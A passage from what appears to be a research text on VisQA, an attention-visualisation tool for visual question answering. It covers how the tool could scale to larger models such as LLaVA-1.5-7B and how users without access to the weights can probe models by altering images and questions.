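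Openly available models are often too large for VisQA's display. LXMERT was the largest model Jaunet and colleagues loaded, and they found that summarising and filtering heads became more important as the number of heads grew. They also have limited evidence that LXMERT behaves like the small version. Jaunet's thesis shows that both models lose accuracy in a similar way as answers become rarer, but not that their heads work alike.

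| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 8 | 144 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 28 | 784 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |

PaliGemma-3B has only slightly more heads than the VL-Transformer, which has 136, so its heads would fit on the screen. The number of image tokens is the harder problem. LLaVA-1.5-7B divides an image into 576 tokens, so the final token's row alone has 589,824 attention weights on the image across all heads. That is about eight times as many weights as in all the VL-Transformer's maps for the ten-token banana question.

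Jaunet and colleagues suggest merging image tokens into regions. Merging four-by-four blocks would reduce 576 tokens to 36 regions, as many as VisQA shows now. But a small object such as a knife could share a region with the plate next to it, and the user couldn't tell which one a head attended to. Drawing the weights over the photograph avoids this, but shows only one row at a time.

A user without access to the weights can still change the image and the question. Asking about a black image may reveal the model's default answer, which can replace the missing frequency table, although some models will decline to answer. Recolouring the banana then shows whether the answer follows the image. If the answer stays "yellow", the user cannot tell whether the model failed to perceive the new colour or perceived it and answered "yellow" anyway. To help settle this, the user can place a coloured patch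 beside the banana and ask the model to compare the two colours. Correct comparisons across several colours would show that the model can perceive the banana's colour.
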